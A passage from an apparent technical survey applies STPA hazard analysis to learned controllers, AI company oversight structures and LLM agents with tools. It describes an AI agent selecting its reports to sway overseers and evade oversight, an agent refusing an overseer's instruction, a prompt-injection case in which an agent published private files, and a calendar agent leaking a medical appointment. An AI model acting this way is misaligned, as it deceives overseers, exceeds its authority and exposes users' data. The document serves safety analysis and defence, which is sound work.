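Designers can also limit what the network's commands can do, without fully understanding the network. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the output of an unverified main controller, and a backup controller replaces that output when it would be unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) is a tutorial on the technique. The monitor's design doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so the main controller can be a network or a person.

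Auto GCAS, which prevents F-16 fighters from colliding with the ground, is an example with a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft went into a dive. The system detected the impending collision, rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The monitor has to act before the system breaks a limit. In the tutorial's example, a wingman must stay at least 30 metres from its lead. If it is directly behind the lead, closing the gap at 20 m/s, and can slow down by at most 5 m/s every second, it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop closing. It therefore has to start braking by the time it is 70 metres away. At 50 metres it has not broken the limit, but it can no longer avoid doing so. The tutorial therefore distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the limits now, from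 the safe set, which contains the states from which the system can keep obeying them.

The wingman's margin, h, can be written as:

h = d − 30 − v² / (2a)

Here d is the distance to the lead, v is the closing speed and a is the strongest possible deceleration. The state is in the safe set when h is zero or more.

Some monitors switch to a backup manoeuvre at the boundary, as Auto GCAS does. Have Leash uses a filter, which makes the smallest change to the network's command that keeps the aircraft safe. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit becomes stricter as h gets smaller. If h may fall by at most half its value per second (an illustrative choice), the filter requires the following at a closing speed of 20 m/s:

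| Distance to lead | Margin h | Minimum deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 110 m | 40 m | None |
| 90 m | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 10 m | 3.75 m/s² |
| 70 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² |
| 50 m | −20 m | Too late |

If the network already brakes hard enough, the filter passes its command on unchanged. If the network commands more speed at 80 metres, the filter brakes instead, whether the bad command came from a gap in the training data, a badly chosen reward or a fault in a layer. The analyst can therefore write a useful constraint without fully working out why the network would issue a bad command, which is hard to do for a network.

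### New hazards from the monitor

The filter is itself a controller with a process model. In the example, that model must include the distance, the closing speed and how hard the aircraft can brake. If the position report is one second old and shows 80 metres, the real distance is 60 metres. The filter then calculates a margin of 10 metres when the true margin is −10. An error in its model of the aircraft has a similar effect. If the aircraft can slow by only 4 m/s each second, it needs 50 metres to stop closing, not 40. According to the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, safety guarantees based on a model are invalid when the real system differs from it significantly.

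In Have Leash, the network and the filter receive the same position reports, so a wrong report could cause the network to send an unsafe command and the filter to pass it. The filter protects against bad decisions by the network, but much less against bad information shared by both. A separate monitor returns control to a safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits such as speed and angle of attack, and the pilot can also take over at any time. The monitor uses the airframe's data too, so the main independent source of information is the pilot's view through the window. An operational version with nobody on board would need another independent source.

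The analysis by Hobbs and colleagues treats the filter's commands as control actions and finds ways in which they could be unsafe. The table gives some of the causes and responses:

| How the filter could fail to keep the aircraft safe | Response in the analysis |
|---|---|
| The aircraft is in a condition that the filter's design does not cover | Design the filter for the whole permitted range of flight |
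| A position report is wrong | Check it against earlier reports and the aircraft's limits, and alert the pilot |
| Someone enters the wrong boundary or separation distance | Make the units clear and check the values |
| The filter sends speed in feet per second, but the next component reads it as knots | Agree on units and format |
| The calculation takes too long | Require a result within part of the available time |
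| Someone switches the filter on when the aircraft is already too close | Warn them first |
| The filter avoids the lead but steers into its jet wash | Have the safety pilot watch for this |

The error in units would make the commanded speed about 1.7 times too high. The last row differs because the filter could work correctly and still cause a loss of control. It enforces separation and airspace limits but has no information about the turbulent air behind the lead. The network was trained with a penalty for flying there, so its original command may be safer in this respect than the filter's replacement.

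Unnecessary interventions are also hazardous. In Have Leash they can end a test early and lose data, which counts as a failed mission. With Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, and they would then have no protection in a real dive. Its developers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", and the tutorial reports that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. The designers used tests with pilots to decide how late the system should act, and treated a pull-up as justified only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground.

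Have Leash was a plan, so the STPA does not show how well its filter would work, but later research supplies some of the evidence. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation of the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in which a similar filter changed a neural network's commands to avoid another aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a filter flew on the real X-62 in September 2024 and completed all 14 of its test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. These flights support the claim that a filter can hold a real aircraft within set limits, but they did not test the unusual commands that a neural network might produce, because a person supplied the commands.

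### Choosing between the three responses

The three approaches require different knowledge and leave different gaps:

| | Looking inside | Testing from outside | Constraining the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | DeepSTPA, mathematical proof | RL-STPA, BEACON | Have Leash, Auto GCAS |
| What engineers need | The network's design and training process, or a precise definition of safe behaviour | A trained network and a realistic simulator | Measurable limits, accurate data and a backup that works |
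| What they gain | Possible causes, or a proof for a limited problem | Conditions in which the network fails | Protection from stated hazards, whatever the cause of the bad command |
| What they can miss | How a detail of the network leads to a hazard | Rare failures and unrealistic simulation | Hazards that nobody stated or that the sensors can't measure |

For a controller that moves a vehicle, the strongest argument is for constraining the output, because this doesn't depend on explaining the network. The other approaches are still useful alongside it. On the forest drone, a filter could enforce the 0.25-metre separation using the distance sensor. By testing the drone in wind, the designers could find out when it can no longer stop in time, which the filter has to account for, and how often the filter intervenes. A network that needs correcting every few seconds is a poor controller even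 if the drone never hits a tree, and the tutorial says that run-time assurance should not replace all confidence in the main controller.

Constraining the output works much less well for a network that interprets sensor data. If a car's vision network fails to detect a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the same network will miss the pedestrian too and won't brake. A second sensor such as radar may help, but someone still has to define what the monitor should treat as a person. The National Academies point out that engineers don't know how to write a formal specification even for whether an image contains a car.

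Designers can add a detector for unfamiliar objects or for conditions outside those the system was built for. But the detector is often a learned component too, and can make errors. It may overlook a new kind of vehicle that differs from familiar ones in a way that never varied in the training data. The National Academies advise slowing down and gathering more information when the system is uncertain, and collecting data on new cases and retraining. Collecting data and retraining form a control loop outside the vehicle, and the people who choose the data and approve the new version are controllers in it.

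## Training, deployment and oversight as control structures

An analyst can also apply STPA to the people who retrain a car's vision network and approve each new version. The network helps control the car, but in this wider control structure the developers control the network, through decisions such as which pictures to collect. DeepSTPA adds developers to the control structure mainly to explain errors in a network. Other researchers start from the organisation and ask whether each person in it has the authority and information to prevent a hazard.

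Feedback in this wider loop can take months or may never arrive. An autobrake receives new wheel speeds many times a second, but a data team may learn of a gap in its training images only after an accident.

### Who controls a learned component

Several groups usually share the work of building, releasing and supervising a learned component. The table shows a typical division:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it needs |
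|---|---|---|
| Data team | Chooses sources, labels and exclusions | The errors the trained model makes, and the kinds of data that cause them |
| Developers | Choose the model's design and what training rewards | Test results and incidents in service |
| Evaluators | Choose the tests and the pass marks | How people will use the model, and failures in service that the tests missed |
| Managers | Set deadlines; approve, restrict or withdraw a release | Test results with their limits, and reports from monitoring |
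| Regulators | Set requirements and demand information | Incident reports and independent audits |

Evaluators can be hard to place in the hierarchy. Their verdict is a control action if a failed test blocks a release, but it is only feedback if managers can release the model anyway. In that case, the analyst has to ask why a manager might ignore the verdict.

### Nine diagrams for three systems

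Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to the development and use of three systems:

- **Sepsis warning:** a linear regression model, which combines measurements using fixed weights, estimates whether a premature baby is developing sepsis before a doctor suspects it. The doctor makes the final decision.
- **Insulin dosing:** a program trained by reinforcement learning sets the doses for an artificial pancreas, with nobody approving each one.
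- **Storyboarding:** artists use a transformer-based generative model to turn text into images when planning videos.

Each of the three systems has three control diagrams. Five of the nine diagrams cover development and four cover use. None has a boundary that contains only the model. Developers choose a model's data and design but not what it learns, which makes it difficult to treat the model as a separate system under their control.

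The software's position in the hierarchy can depend on local rules. A sepsis warning is feedback if the doctor is free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the warning becomes a control action and the software sits above the doctor.

Rismani and colleagues sorted the UCAs into three types: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and poor communication. A review that examines each component separately is most likely to miss the last two. In one UCA, the team preparing the sepsis data selects variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion. Suppose one variable records whether a doctor has ordered a blood test. The model could score well in tests by recognising babies whose doctors are already worried, but in use it would raise the alarm only after the doctor had acted. One of the study's hazards, a model that does not meet its performance requirements,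 is too narrow to cover this case, because the data would be accurate and the model would meet its accuracy target.

In the storyboarding analysis, an analyst responsible for preventing social harms gives safety requirements to a product manager, who passes them to the data scientists. The analyst gets no feedback from the data scientists and so cannot tell whether the dataset meets the requirements. The company may therefore need a data approval step. The analyst may also have too little time to review the dataset before launch. Rismani and colleagues found missing feedback between teams in all three cases. For example, model developers often use a dataset that another group collected earlier and have no way to report problems to that group.

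Such gaps can make two acceptable components unsafe together. For example, the data scientists might leave some violent images in the dataset because they expect a filter to block violent output, while the filter's developers might make it lenient because they expect the dataset to contain no such images. The dataset and the filter could each pass a separate review.

The lead author carried out all three analyses, then checked them against published research and with experts. Nobody reviewed the same systems component by component, so the study shows that STPA can describe these problems but does not measure how often the usual reviews miss them. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that modelling a system as control and feedback does not capture joint decisions and social influence well. A control diagram can show that a product manager passes on requirements, but not that the data scientists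 feel unable to question them.

### Stopping a frontier model in time

Three later analyses concern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) or agents that could use such models to carry out tasks with some independence. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined an agent that does research inside an AI company and can read and change sensitive code. He took the setting from a published outline of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. He focused on the hazard that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company.

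*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) gives a general table of reasons people might lose control of a system that contains AI. It applies the table to a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent monitors chats for bomb threats. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) analyses a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which the paper reconstructs from developers' public documents and legislation.

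| | Research agent | Chat monitor | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Hazards | 18 | 1 | 8 |
| Control actions | Numbered up to at least 24 | 5 listed | 7 |
| UCAs | 15 shown, for four of the control actions | 4 | 22 |

"Loss of control" has different meanings in these studies. Barrett and colleagues apply it whenever a system breaks its safety constraints, so a single missed bomb threat could count. Carlucci and colleagues reserve it for cases where people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

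The counts mostly reflect how much detail each team chose to give. Mylius developed four UCAs into loss scenarios as a demonstration. For the coding agent, a language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios from the 22 UCAs, and a second copy of the model grouped them into 35 types. Carlucci and colleagues checked the scenarios but warn that using the model may have skewed which ones they considered. One of the four UCAs for the chat monitor is that the human controller "believes the AI agent is safe" and returns it to service. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, that belief is a cause and belongs in a loss scenario.

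All three analyses include the same basic unsafe control action (UCA), stopping or restricting the agent too late, but their explanations differ. In a scenario from Mylius, the safeguards team detects an attempt to send out data but lets the agent finish an urgent project under closer monitoring. Competition makes the delay attractive, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers.

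Carlucci and colleagues point to slow approval procedures and queued alerts. In the arrangement they reconstructed, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. If the agent made a harmful change in the last two minutes of a session, other software could use it for half an hour before anyone looked at it.

Barrett and colleagues add that an organisation may rely on an AI system so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off, even when they recognise that they should. A better off switch would not solve this problem, nor would it stop managers or regulators from relaxing a rule because no accident has happened, when the reason may have been luck.

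The teams make fairly modest claims about what STPA added. Mylius found human and organisational causes that the safety case outline had not made explicit. He notes that the outline did not aim to be exhaustive and that other systematic methods might find the same causes. Barrett and colleagues found their table easy to apply and many of its rows relevant, but did not compare it with another method. They also did not analyse managers and regulators in detail.

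Carlucci and colleagues report that their methods produced findings that an analysis of the model alone would have missed. This is true almost by definition, because a test of a model's abilities does not examine who is allowed to switch it off. The point still matters if a company treats such tests as its main evidence of safety.

### Gaps in the published chain of authority

Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method for early designs, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA). The analyst takes a description of how an organisation should work and checks whether each control action has a controller and feedback. AI companies do not publish a single description of this kind, so the team wrote one using safety policies, company reports and laws, including California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks.

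The team identified 21 control relationships. For four of them, the public sources name no controller:

- maintaining the policy on what the agent may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, with a summary every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

SB 53 requires incident reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. If nobody clearly has this duty, a regulator who receives no reports cannot tell whether no incidents occurred or staff failed to report them. Carlucci and colleagues stress that a company may have assigned these duties without saying so publicly.

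They also report that the sources name someone who can expand a model's use but nobody who can reduce it. Their own table only partly supports this, since it lists a senior safety officer who can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The clearer gap is that nobody has stated authority to pause a model already in use when confidence in it falls.

A published policy also cannot show whether a control still works. Staff may add exceptions to the access rules, or code changes may increase while the number of reviewers stays the same. Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators consider requiring regular reports of figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention and the number and age of exceptions. The public would see summaries, and an auditor would receive the sensitive details in confidence. In STPA's terms, this would give the regulator better feedback,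 although the regulator would still need the authority to act on it.

### A release decision based on a poor report

The public sources describe no feedback for two of the safety officer's decisions: how far to expand or restrict a model's capabilities and use, and whether to permit temporary use inside the company before a full audit is complete. The illustrative analysis below adds an evaluation report as one source of feedback and examines how the report could mislead the officer.

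The hazard, taken from Carlucci and colleagues, is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities or independence. The control action is "approve release", which here includes temporary permission.

| Type | UCA |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The officer does not approve a version that repairs a dangerous fault in the one already in use |
| Provided | The officer approves a version when the safeguards do not match its abilities |
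| Wrong timing or order | The officer approves a version before the safeguards it needs are in place |
| Wrong duration | The officer leaves temporary permission in force after the model has outgrown its safeguards |

Suppose the company wants its coding agent to take on day-long tasks, and a full evaluation takes seven days. The evaluators start testing version 1 on day 0. On day 5 the developers finish version 2, which can work longer without help. The launch is due on day 6, so the officer approves version 2 before any report arrives.

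Waiting one more day would not be enough, because the report that arrives on day 7 describes version 1. The report is accurate, but an officer who assumes that the two versions behave alike now has a false process model. The quarry's hauler had a similar problem when it obeyed a command that had been correct when fleet control sent it.

Now suppose the report covers version 2 and arrives in time. Its summary reads "passed, no unsafe changes". The full results show that the evaluators ran 60 tasks, none longer than an hour. With no failures in 60 independent tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence, because 0.951⁶⁰ is about 0.05. If the agent does 1,000 similar tasks a day, that rate would mean about 49 unsafe changes a day. The evaluation also didn't cover day-long tasks, which are the reason for the release.

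Each fault in the report needs a different constraint:

| What the officer receives | What the officer takes to be true | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| No report before the decision | Nobody has found a problem | The officer must not approve a version without a report |
| A report on version 1 | Version 2 behaves like version 1 | Each approval must apply only to the version tested |
| A summary that says "passed" | The agent is safe on day-long tasks | The report must state the number, length and conditions of the tests, and what the evaluators did not test |

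The first two constraints create a problem like the drone operator's endless review. If the developers finish a new version every five days and an evaluation takes seven, the newest version never has a report. The company could freeze one version until its evaluation ends, but this might delay a repair to the version in use. The officer needs a safe option in the meantime, such as limiting the agent to short tasks that a person checks. Carlucci and colleagues state a similar but more general requirement that the company detect when a model outgrows its safeguards and either improve the safeguards or restrict the model.

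The officer may also understand a good report perfectly and still wrongly approve the release to keep up with a competitor, as in the delayed shutdown that Mylius describes. Even a well-founded approval can leave a gap in monitoring if the software is still set up for the old version. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a model upgrade can change an agent's behaviour overnight, so the release procedure should include adjusting the monitors.

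### An AI system that models its overseers

In the release example, people test and restrict the agent. A capable agent might also have a model of those people, including what they check and how they are likely to respond. If so, it is unclear whether the agent still counts as the controlled process.

In an STPA diagram, a controlled process can also be a controller and can have its own model of whoever controls it. For example, air traffic control directs an airline crew, and the crew has its own model of air traffic control. Carlucci and colleagues draw a coding agent in both roles, with engineers controlling the agent and the agent controlling the code. Barrett and colleagues allow the controlled process to include an AI system that models its human controller. They argue that STPA already covers people, who can understand their situation and deceive others, and that a chief executive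 can control an organisation whose combined intelligence far exceeds their own. But they note that AI may differ from people in its speed and in how widely it could deceive, so success with human organisations is limited evidence about AI.

Feedback is the harder problem, because STPA's third step checks only control actions for unsafe behavior and leaves feedback to the fourth. This suits a wheel-speed sensor, whose signal does not depend on what the autobrake will do next. But an AI system that can predict its overseers' reactions might select what it reports to influence their decision. The control diagram would still show the report as feedback, but it would work like a command. An AI system whose goals conflict with those of its overseers might try to evade their oversight this way.

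An analyst could cover this by drawing a second loop, with the AI system as the controller and the officer's decision as the controlled process. Reporting a result is then a control action, and one unsafe control action is reporting an incomplete result when the officer is deciding on a release. The resulting constraint cannot rely on the system's cooperation, so the officer needs evidence that comes from another source and that the system does not alter. One constraint from Carlucci and colleagues requires evaluation criteria, monitoring tools and training data to be independent of the system in this way.

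An agent can also affect its own oversight without acting strategically. Carlucci and colleagues found an example with a third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard. As the coding agent contributes more code, tests and documentation, reviewers increasingly judge its new work against its old work, so a systematic error can become the standard for what is normal. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and the team accepts that an agent adapting strategically to its controls would violate this assumption. The constraint on independent evaluation applies whether or not the agent is acting strategically.

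Disobedience can also be safe. In one scenario from Barrett and colleagues, the overseers tell the chat monitor to flag every message containing a certain term. The agent refuses because it predicts that the false alarms would overwhelm the staff. If the overseers treat this refusal as a fault and force the change, the staff will be more likely to miss a real threat. The agent has the better process model here, but the overseers may be unable to tell a helpful refusal from a harmful one. They need to know why the agent refused, and its own explanation may be unreliable.

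Rismani and colleagues did not study any agents of this kind, but they expect that mapping what people can and cannot control would help identify uncontrollable systems. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework could apply to AI with general abilities at or beyond the human level. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible for such a system, trying to draw one may help designers realise that they should not build it. That would work only if the problem appeared in the diagram. A company could have every controller and feedback path in place while its safety officer still relied on evidence that the AI system had influenced.

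## Language-model agents and enforceable limits on data and tools

A safety officer who cannot trust an AI agent's reports can still limit what the agent can do. For an aircraft flown by a neural network, a filter can enforce a minimum distance because sensors can measure distance. For an agent that reads documents and sends email, the limits have to cover where data may go and which actions must come before others. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes using STPA to find such limits and information flow control (IFC) to enforce them. IFC is a security technique that labels data and blocks any movement of data that breaks a stated policy.

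### How an agent chooses its next action

An agent of this kind is a language model connected to tools, such as a calendar, a search engine or an email account. It works in a loop:

1. The model receives a text, called the context, with its instructions, the user's request and the results so far.
2. The model either gives an answer or requests a tool, for example "send email" with an address and a message.
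3. A surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the context.
4. The model receives the longer context, and the loop repeats.

In an ordinary autobrake, the wheel-speed signal changes one variable, and an engineer can trace which rules use it. A language-model agent adds each tool's output to the text on which it bases every later decision. The title of a calendar entry can affect whom the agent emails, and a sentence on a web page can affect which file it deletes. An agent with five sources of information and four tools that change something has 5 × 4 = 20 possible paths from a source to an action. Adding one tool that both provides information and changes something raises this to 6 × 5 = 30.

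The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools from different providers, makes it easy to add tools, and with them new paths for data. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which an agent followed instructions that someone had planted, read files from a private project and published their contents. Reading and publishing are both normal tasks for a coding agent, and the harm came from doing one after the other. In STPA-Sec, the planted text would count as an attack, but an agent could also combine the two steps by mistake.

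Developers often have a second model check the agent's actions, which reduces the number of leaks but cannot rule them out. Suppose the second model catches 99% of attempts to extract data. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Developers can also have the agent ask the user to approve each action, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them.

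Information-flow control (IFC) attaches a label to each piece of data, and anything made from several pieces takes the strictest of their labels. A program then compares the label with the destination, instead of trying to recognise a bad message. Labelling is difficult with an agent, because one private item in the context could cause everything the model writes afterwards to be labelled private. Researchers have tried hiding some items from the model, or tracking which ones influenced a particular output.

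### The calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues work through an example in which an agent resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. Its three tools list all events with their details, update an event, and send an email. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, from noon to 1 pm the next day. The agent finds a work meeting with Bob at noon and asks whether to move it to 3 pm. The user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change without checking the email with the user, and the email reveals the appointment. No attacker or tool failure is involved.

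To anticipate such problems, Doshi and colleagues adapt the start of STPA. They list the people whom the agent affects, including those who never use it, and what each person values. Turning each value around gives a loss. They then ask what the agent could do to cause the loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements:

| Person | Value | Loss | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
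| User | Privacy | Private information leaks | Emails include only essential event details, and nothing private without the user's permission |
| Other attendees | Timely communication | News of a change arrives late | The agent promptly tells all other attendees about each change |

A language model may interpret these sentences differently from one occasion to the next, so Doshi and colleagues turn each into a rule that a program can check:

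- **Data-flow rule:** the details of an event are private to everyone who is not attending it. Information derived from them is at least as private. An email must not contain data that are private to its recipient.
- **Ordering rule:** directly after each call to the update tool, the agent must send one email to every attendee.

Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so the data-flow rule blocks the email whatever the appointment's title is. A second model would instead have to judge whether the title is sensitive, and a title such as "Dr Lee, room 4" would give it little information.

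Derived information is harder to handle. The agent moved the meeting because of the appointment, so the new time is derived from private information. Read strictly, the data-flow rule forbids telling Bob the new time, while the ordering rule requires it. Thomas's test for conflicting requirements would detect this conflict. The designers could treat the user's "yes" as permission to share the time but not the reason, since the data-flow rule lets users confirm privacy labels.

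### Four levels of enforcement

Doshi and colleagues divide the rules into four levels, according to how much freedom the agent has:

| Level | Effect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The agent can never do this | Put private data in an email |
| Require | The agent must do this | Email each attendee after an update |
| Allow | The agent can do this without asking | Send the first notice of a change |
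| Ask the user | The agent must wait for an answer | Include private information in an email |

A separate program has to check each tool call before it runs. If the developers only wrote the rules into the agent's instructions, the rules would be part of the same context as everything else the agent reads, and it may follow other text there instead.

Developers can choose stricter or looser versions of the same rule. The strictest version in the paper forbids any email after the agent has listed the user's events. That would prevent the leak, but the agent has to list events to find a clash, so a separate program would have to tell Bob about the change. Another version hides unrelated events before the model writes the email, leaving only Bob's meeting in the context. A looser one requires confirmation only when the email leaves the company. This would allow the leak in the paper's example,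 because the email went to colleagues.

The checking program also needs to know what each tool does and how private its data are. MCP lets a tool's provider supply a few hints about this, but they are optional, and the protocol advises developers not to trust them. Doshi and colleagues propose making at least three labels compulsory:

- **Capability:** whether the tool can read, write or run programs
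- **Confidentiality:** whether the data are sensitive
- **Trust level:** whether anyone has verified the tool's output

With these labels, a rule can keep all private data from reaching tools that write to the outside world, without naming each tool. A label can also be "unsure", which makes the agent ask the user. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools. For tools from an open market, it would need trusted suppliers or someone to certify the labels, since a careless or dishonest provider could mark private data as public.

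### What the formal check guarantees

To test the idea, the team described the extended protocol in Alloy, a modelling language based on logic. Alloy's analyser is a bounded model checker, which examines every possible case up to a chosen size. The team's model contains tools, messages, labels and steps, and a condition called "private leak" that is true if private data reach an unauthorised tool. The analyser quickly found leaks when the rules were left out and found none when they were included. With the rules in place, the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants, so the rules did not prevent leaks simply by stopping the agent from doing anything.

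Doshi and colleagues present this as a step towards "formal guarantees", and within the model it is stronger than any number of successful tests. But the result holds only up to the chosen size. Three tools allow 3⁵ = 243 sequences of five calls and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of ten, before counting different messages and labels. A check of all sequences of up to five calls cannot rule out a leak that needs six. Doshi and colleagues do not report the size of the cases they checked.

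The guarantee also assumes correct labels. If the user mistypes an address and the calendar therefore lists Bob as an attendee of the medical appointment, the data-flow rule lets the appointment's details reach him.

The check also covers only the hazards that someone thought to describe. The data-flow rule restricts the email tool, but the agent could also use the update tool to write "moved because of a clinic appointment" in the description of Bob's meeting, where Bob would read it. Checking an Alloy model that treated email as the only way to reach Bob would reveal no leak. The more general rule about tools that write to the outside world would catch this, but only if the update tool is labeled as writing text that other people can read.

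Finally, the evidence so far is one small example, in which the team checked a model rather than a working agent. They still planned to build the program that intercepts tool calls, try it on a wider range of tools, and measure how many risky interactions it covers and how often it interrupts users.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, argues more broadly that a STAMP analysis is valid only within the boundary its analysts draw. The more detailed the analysis inside that boundary, the more likely people are to think that a system that passes it is safe. A formal proof could add to this impression, because a manager may remember the word "guarantee" and forget the conditions.

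Someone also has to keep the rules up to date. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' public documents name nobody for this task, and reviewers who look at one change at a time may not notice that the limits are gradually loosening. For the calendar agent, a developer might first exempt colleagues from confirmation, then regular clients, then anyone the user has emailed. Each exception could be reasonable, but together they would leave few emails that need confirmation.

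### Two unsafe control actions for the calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues derive requirements from losses without drawing a control structure or listing UCAs. Both are quick to sketch for such a small system. In the control structure, the user is at the top, the agent is below the user, and the calendar and the other attendees are below the agent. The agent's control actions are "update event" and "send email", and its feedback comes from the list of events and the calendar's response to each update.

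Doshi and colleagues suggest that such an agent could negotiate over email, but none of the three tools in the sketch reads replies. Bob cannot tell the agent that 3 pm does not suit him unless the calendar records his answer.

The two illustrative UCAs below each lead to an additional requirement:

| UCA | Loss scenario | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails a new time when the calendar has not moved the event | The calendar rejects the update, but the ordering rule still requires an email after the call | The agent must wait until the calendar confirms a change before it tells attendees |
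| The agent moves a meeting when someone who must attend is not free at the new time | The agent can see only the user's events, and no tool brings it Bob's reply | The agent must treat the new time as a proposal until everyone who must attend has accepted |

In the first scenario, the formal rule causes the problem. The written requirement applies when the agent updates an event, but the rule applies to every call to the update tool, including calls that fail. After a failed call, Bob would arrive at 3 pm for a meeting that is still in the calendar at noon. Alloy could still confirm that the agent obeys the rule. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's formula for the train door had a similar fault, as it also described a different situation from the written requirement.

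In the second scenario, the agent satisfies both original requirements and Bob promptly receives a discreet email, but he can't attend the meeting. Doshi and colleagues mention mistaken rescheduling of important meetings as a risk, and they offer their two requirements as examples, not a full list. The UCAs are consistent with their analysis, but suggest that the omitted steps are worth the small effort.

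The new requirements also need a second pass of analysis. To learn whether Bob accepts, the agent needs a tool that reads his replies, but the text of those replies would then enter its context and could influence every later action. The designers could limit this risk by having the tool return only "accepted" or "declined". The agent would then know whether Bob accepted, but it would not see a suggestion to meet at 4 pm instead.

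### Ready-made scenarios for generative AI

Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) say in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* that starting an STPA from a blank page is slow even for experts. They were helping the US Department of Defense with how to test generative AI. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant passages to a language model to use in writing an answer.

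Among their sources is earlier work at SEI, the institute behind the drone-swarm wargame. Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, analysed a proposed system for answering questions about military planning orders, which can be over 100 pages long. The loss was a planning decision based on faulty information. He listed 17 UCAs that follow the information from the search software to the reader, including these:

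- The search software does not provide relevant records when they exist.
- The language model gives a response that is not factual.
- The language model provides information that it is not intended to share.
- The system provides its response too late.
- The human does not oversee the system's outputs.

Most of the 17 lack a context. A late answer is unsafe only if someone needs it for a decision, and what the model should share depends on who is asking. For example, the calendar agent may repeat the appointment's title to the user but not to Bob.

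Schulker then compared the UCAs with the measurements researchers used to evaluate language models. He found that some types of measurement were unrelated to the losses in his analysis, and that the research literature did not help to measure cyber and information security risks, which would include unintended sharing. His comparison dates from January 2024, so it does not describe the measurements available now, but the same kind of comparison is a useful way to choose tests.

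Charnetzki and Pomales reduced the possible hazards to six "critical hazard scenarios", because long lists overwhelm the managers and users who have to set priorities. They rated each for a fictional system that helps analysts study business competitors:

| Scenario | Technical risk | Effect on the mission |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious user gets the system to produce malicious content | High | Moderate |
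| A user puts the system to an unauthorised use | Low | Moderate |
| The system produces unacceptable content in response to a harmless request | Low | Low |
| Nobody detects output of unacceptable quality | High | High |
| The user cannot correct output of unacceptable quality | Low | High |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate |

For each scenario, they suggest questions for the people involved and several kinds of test. Testers with full access can measure whether the search software found the right passages and whether the answer is faithful to them. Testers without access to the model can observe whether users notice bad answers. The scenarios are broader than STPA's loss scenarios because they do not trace a particular unsafe command to its causes, so they work best as prompts for a fuller analysis.

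The calendar leak belongs to the third scenario, which has the lowest ratings in the table, but those ratings would not suit the calendar agent. In Charnetzki and Pomales's model, a person decides what to do with the system's output and can discard it. The calendar agent acts on its own output, so the email reaches Bob before the user has read it. An analyst who reuses the six scenarios for an agent therefore has to add the tools and rate the scenarios again.

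### Several agents working together

One agent's output can also go straight into another agent's context. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes how one agent's request, observation or tool result may become the input to a later step. A false statement can therefore pass through several agents before it reaches a person or a tool, even if each agent uses its input sensibly, as the human controllers did in McDermott and Folds's account of misread orders.

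No STPA study of several language-model agents working together seems to have appeared by October 2026. Carlucci and colleagues' control structure has a single coding agent. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) comes closer in that it applies STPA to a tool with several controllers, which helps engineers with hazard analysis. The controllers are a language model, software that validates its output, a voting system, a gate that controls what leaves the tool, and an engineer on call. One hazard is that the tool emails a report before validation errors are resolved, an ordering problem like the calendar's premature notice. But these controllers are stages in checking one product, not agents that divide a task among themselves.

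Research outside STPA gives analysts plenty of material for loss scenarios. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collects problems that developers reported in public projects. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of these problems in terms of STPA and its extensions for multiple controllers.

| Reported problem | Interpretation |
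|---|---|
| The agents kept using "example.com" instead of the domain they had been given | Information missing from the process model |
| The first agent ran, but the ones after it never started | A command that the system did not carry out |
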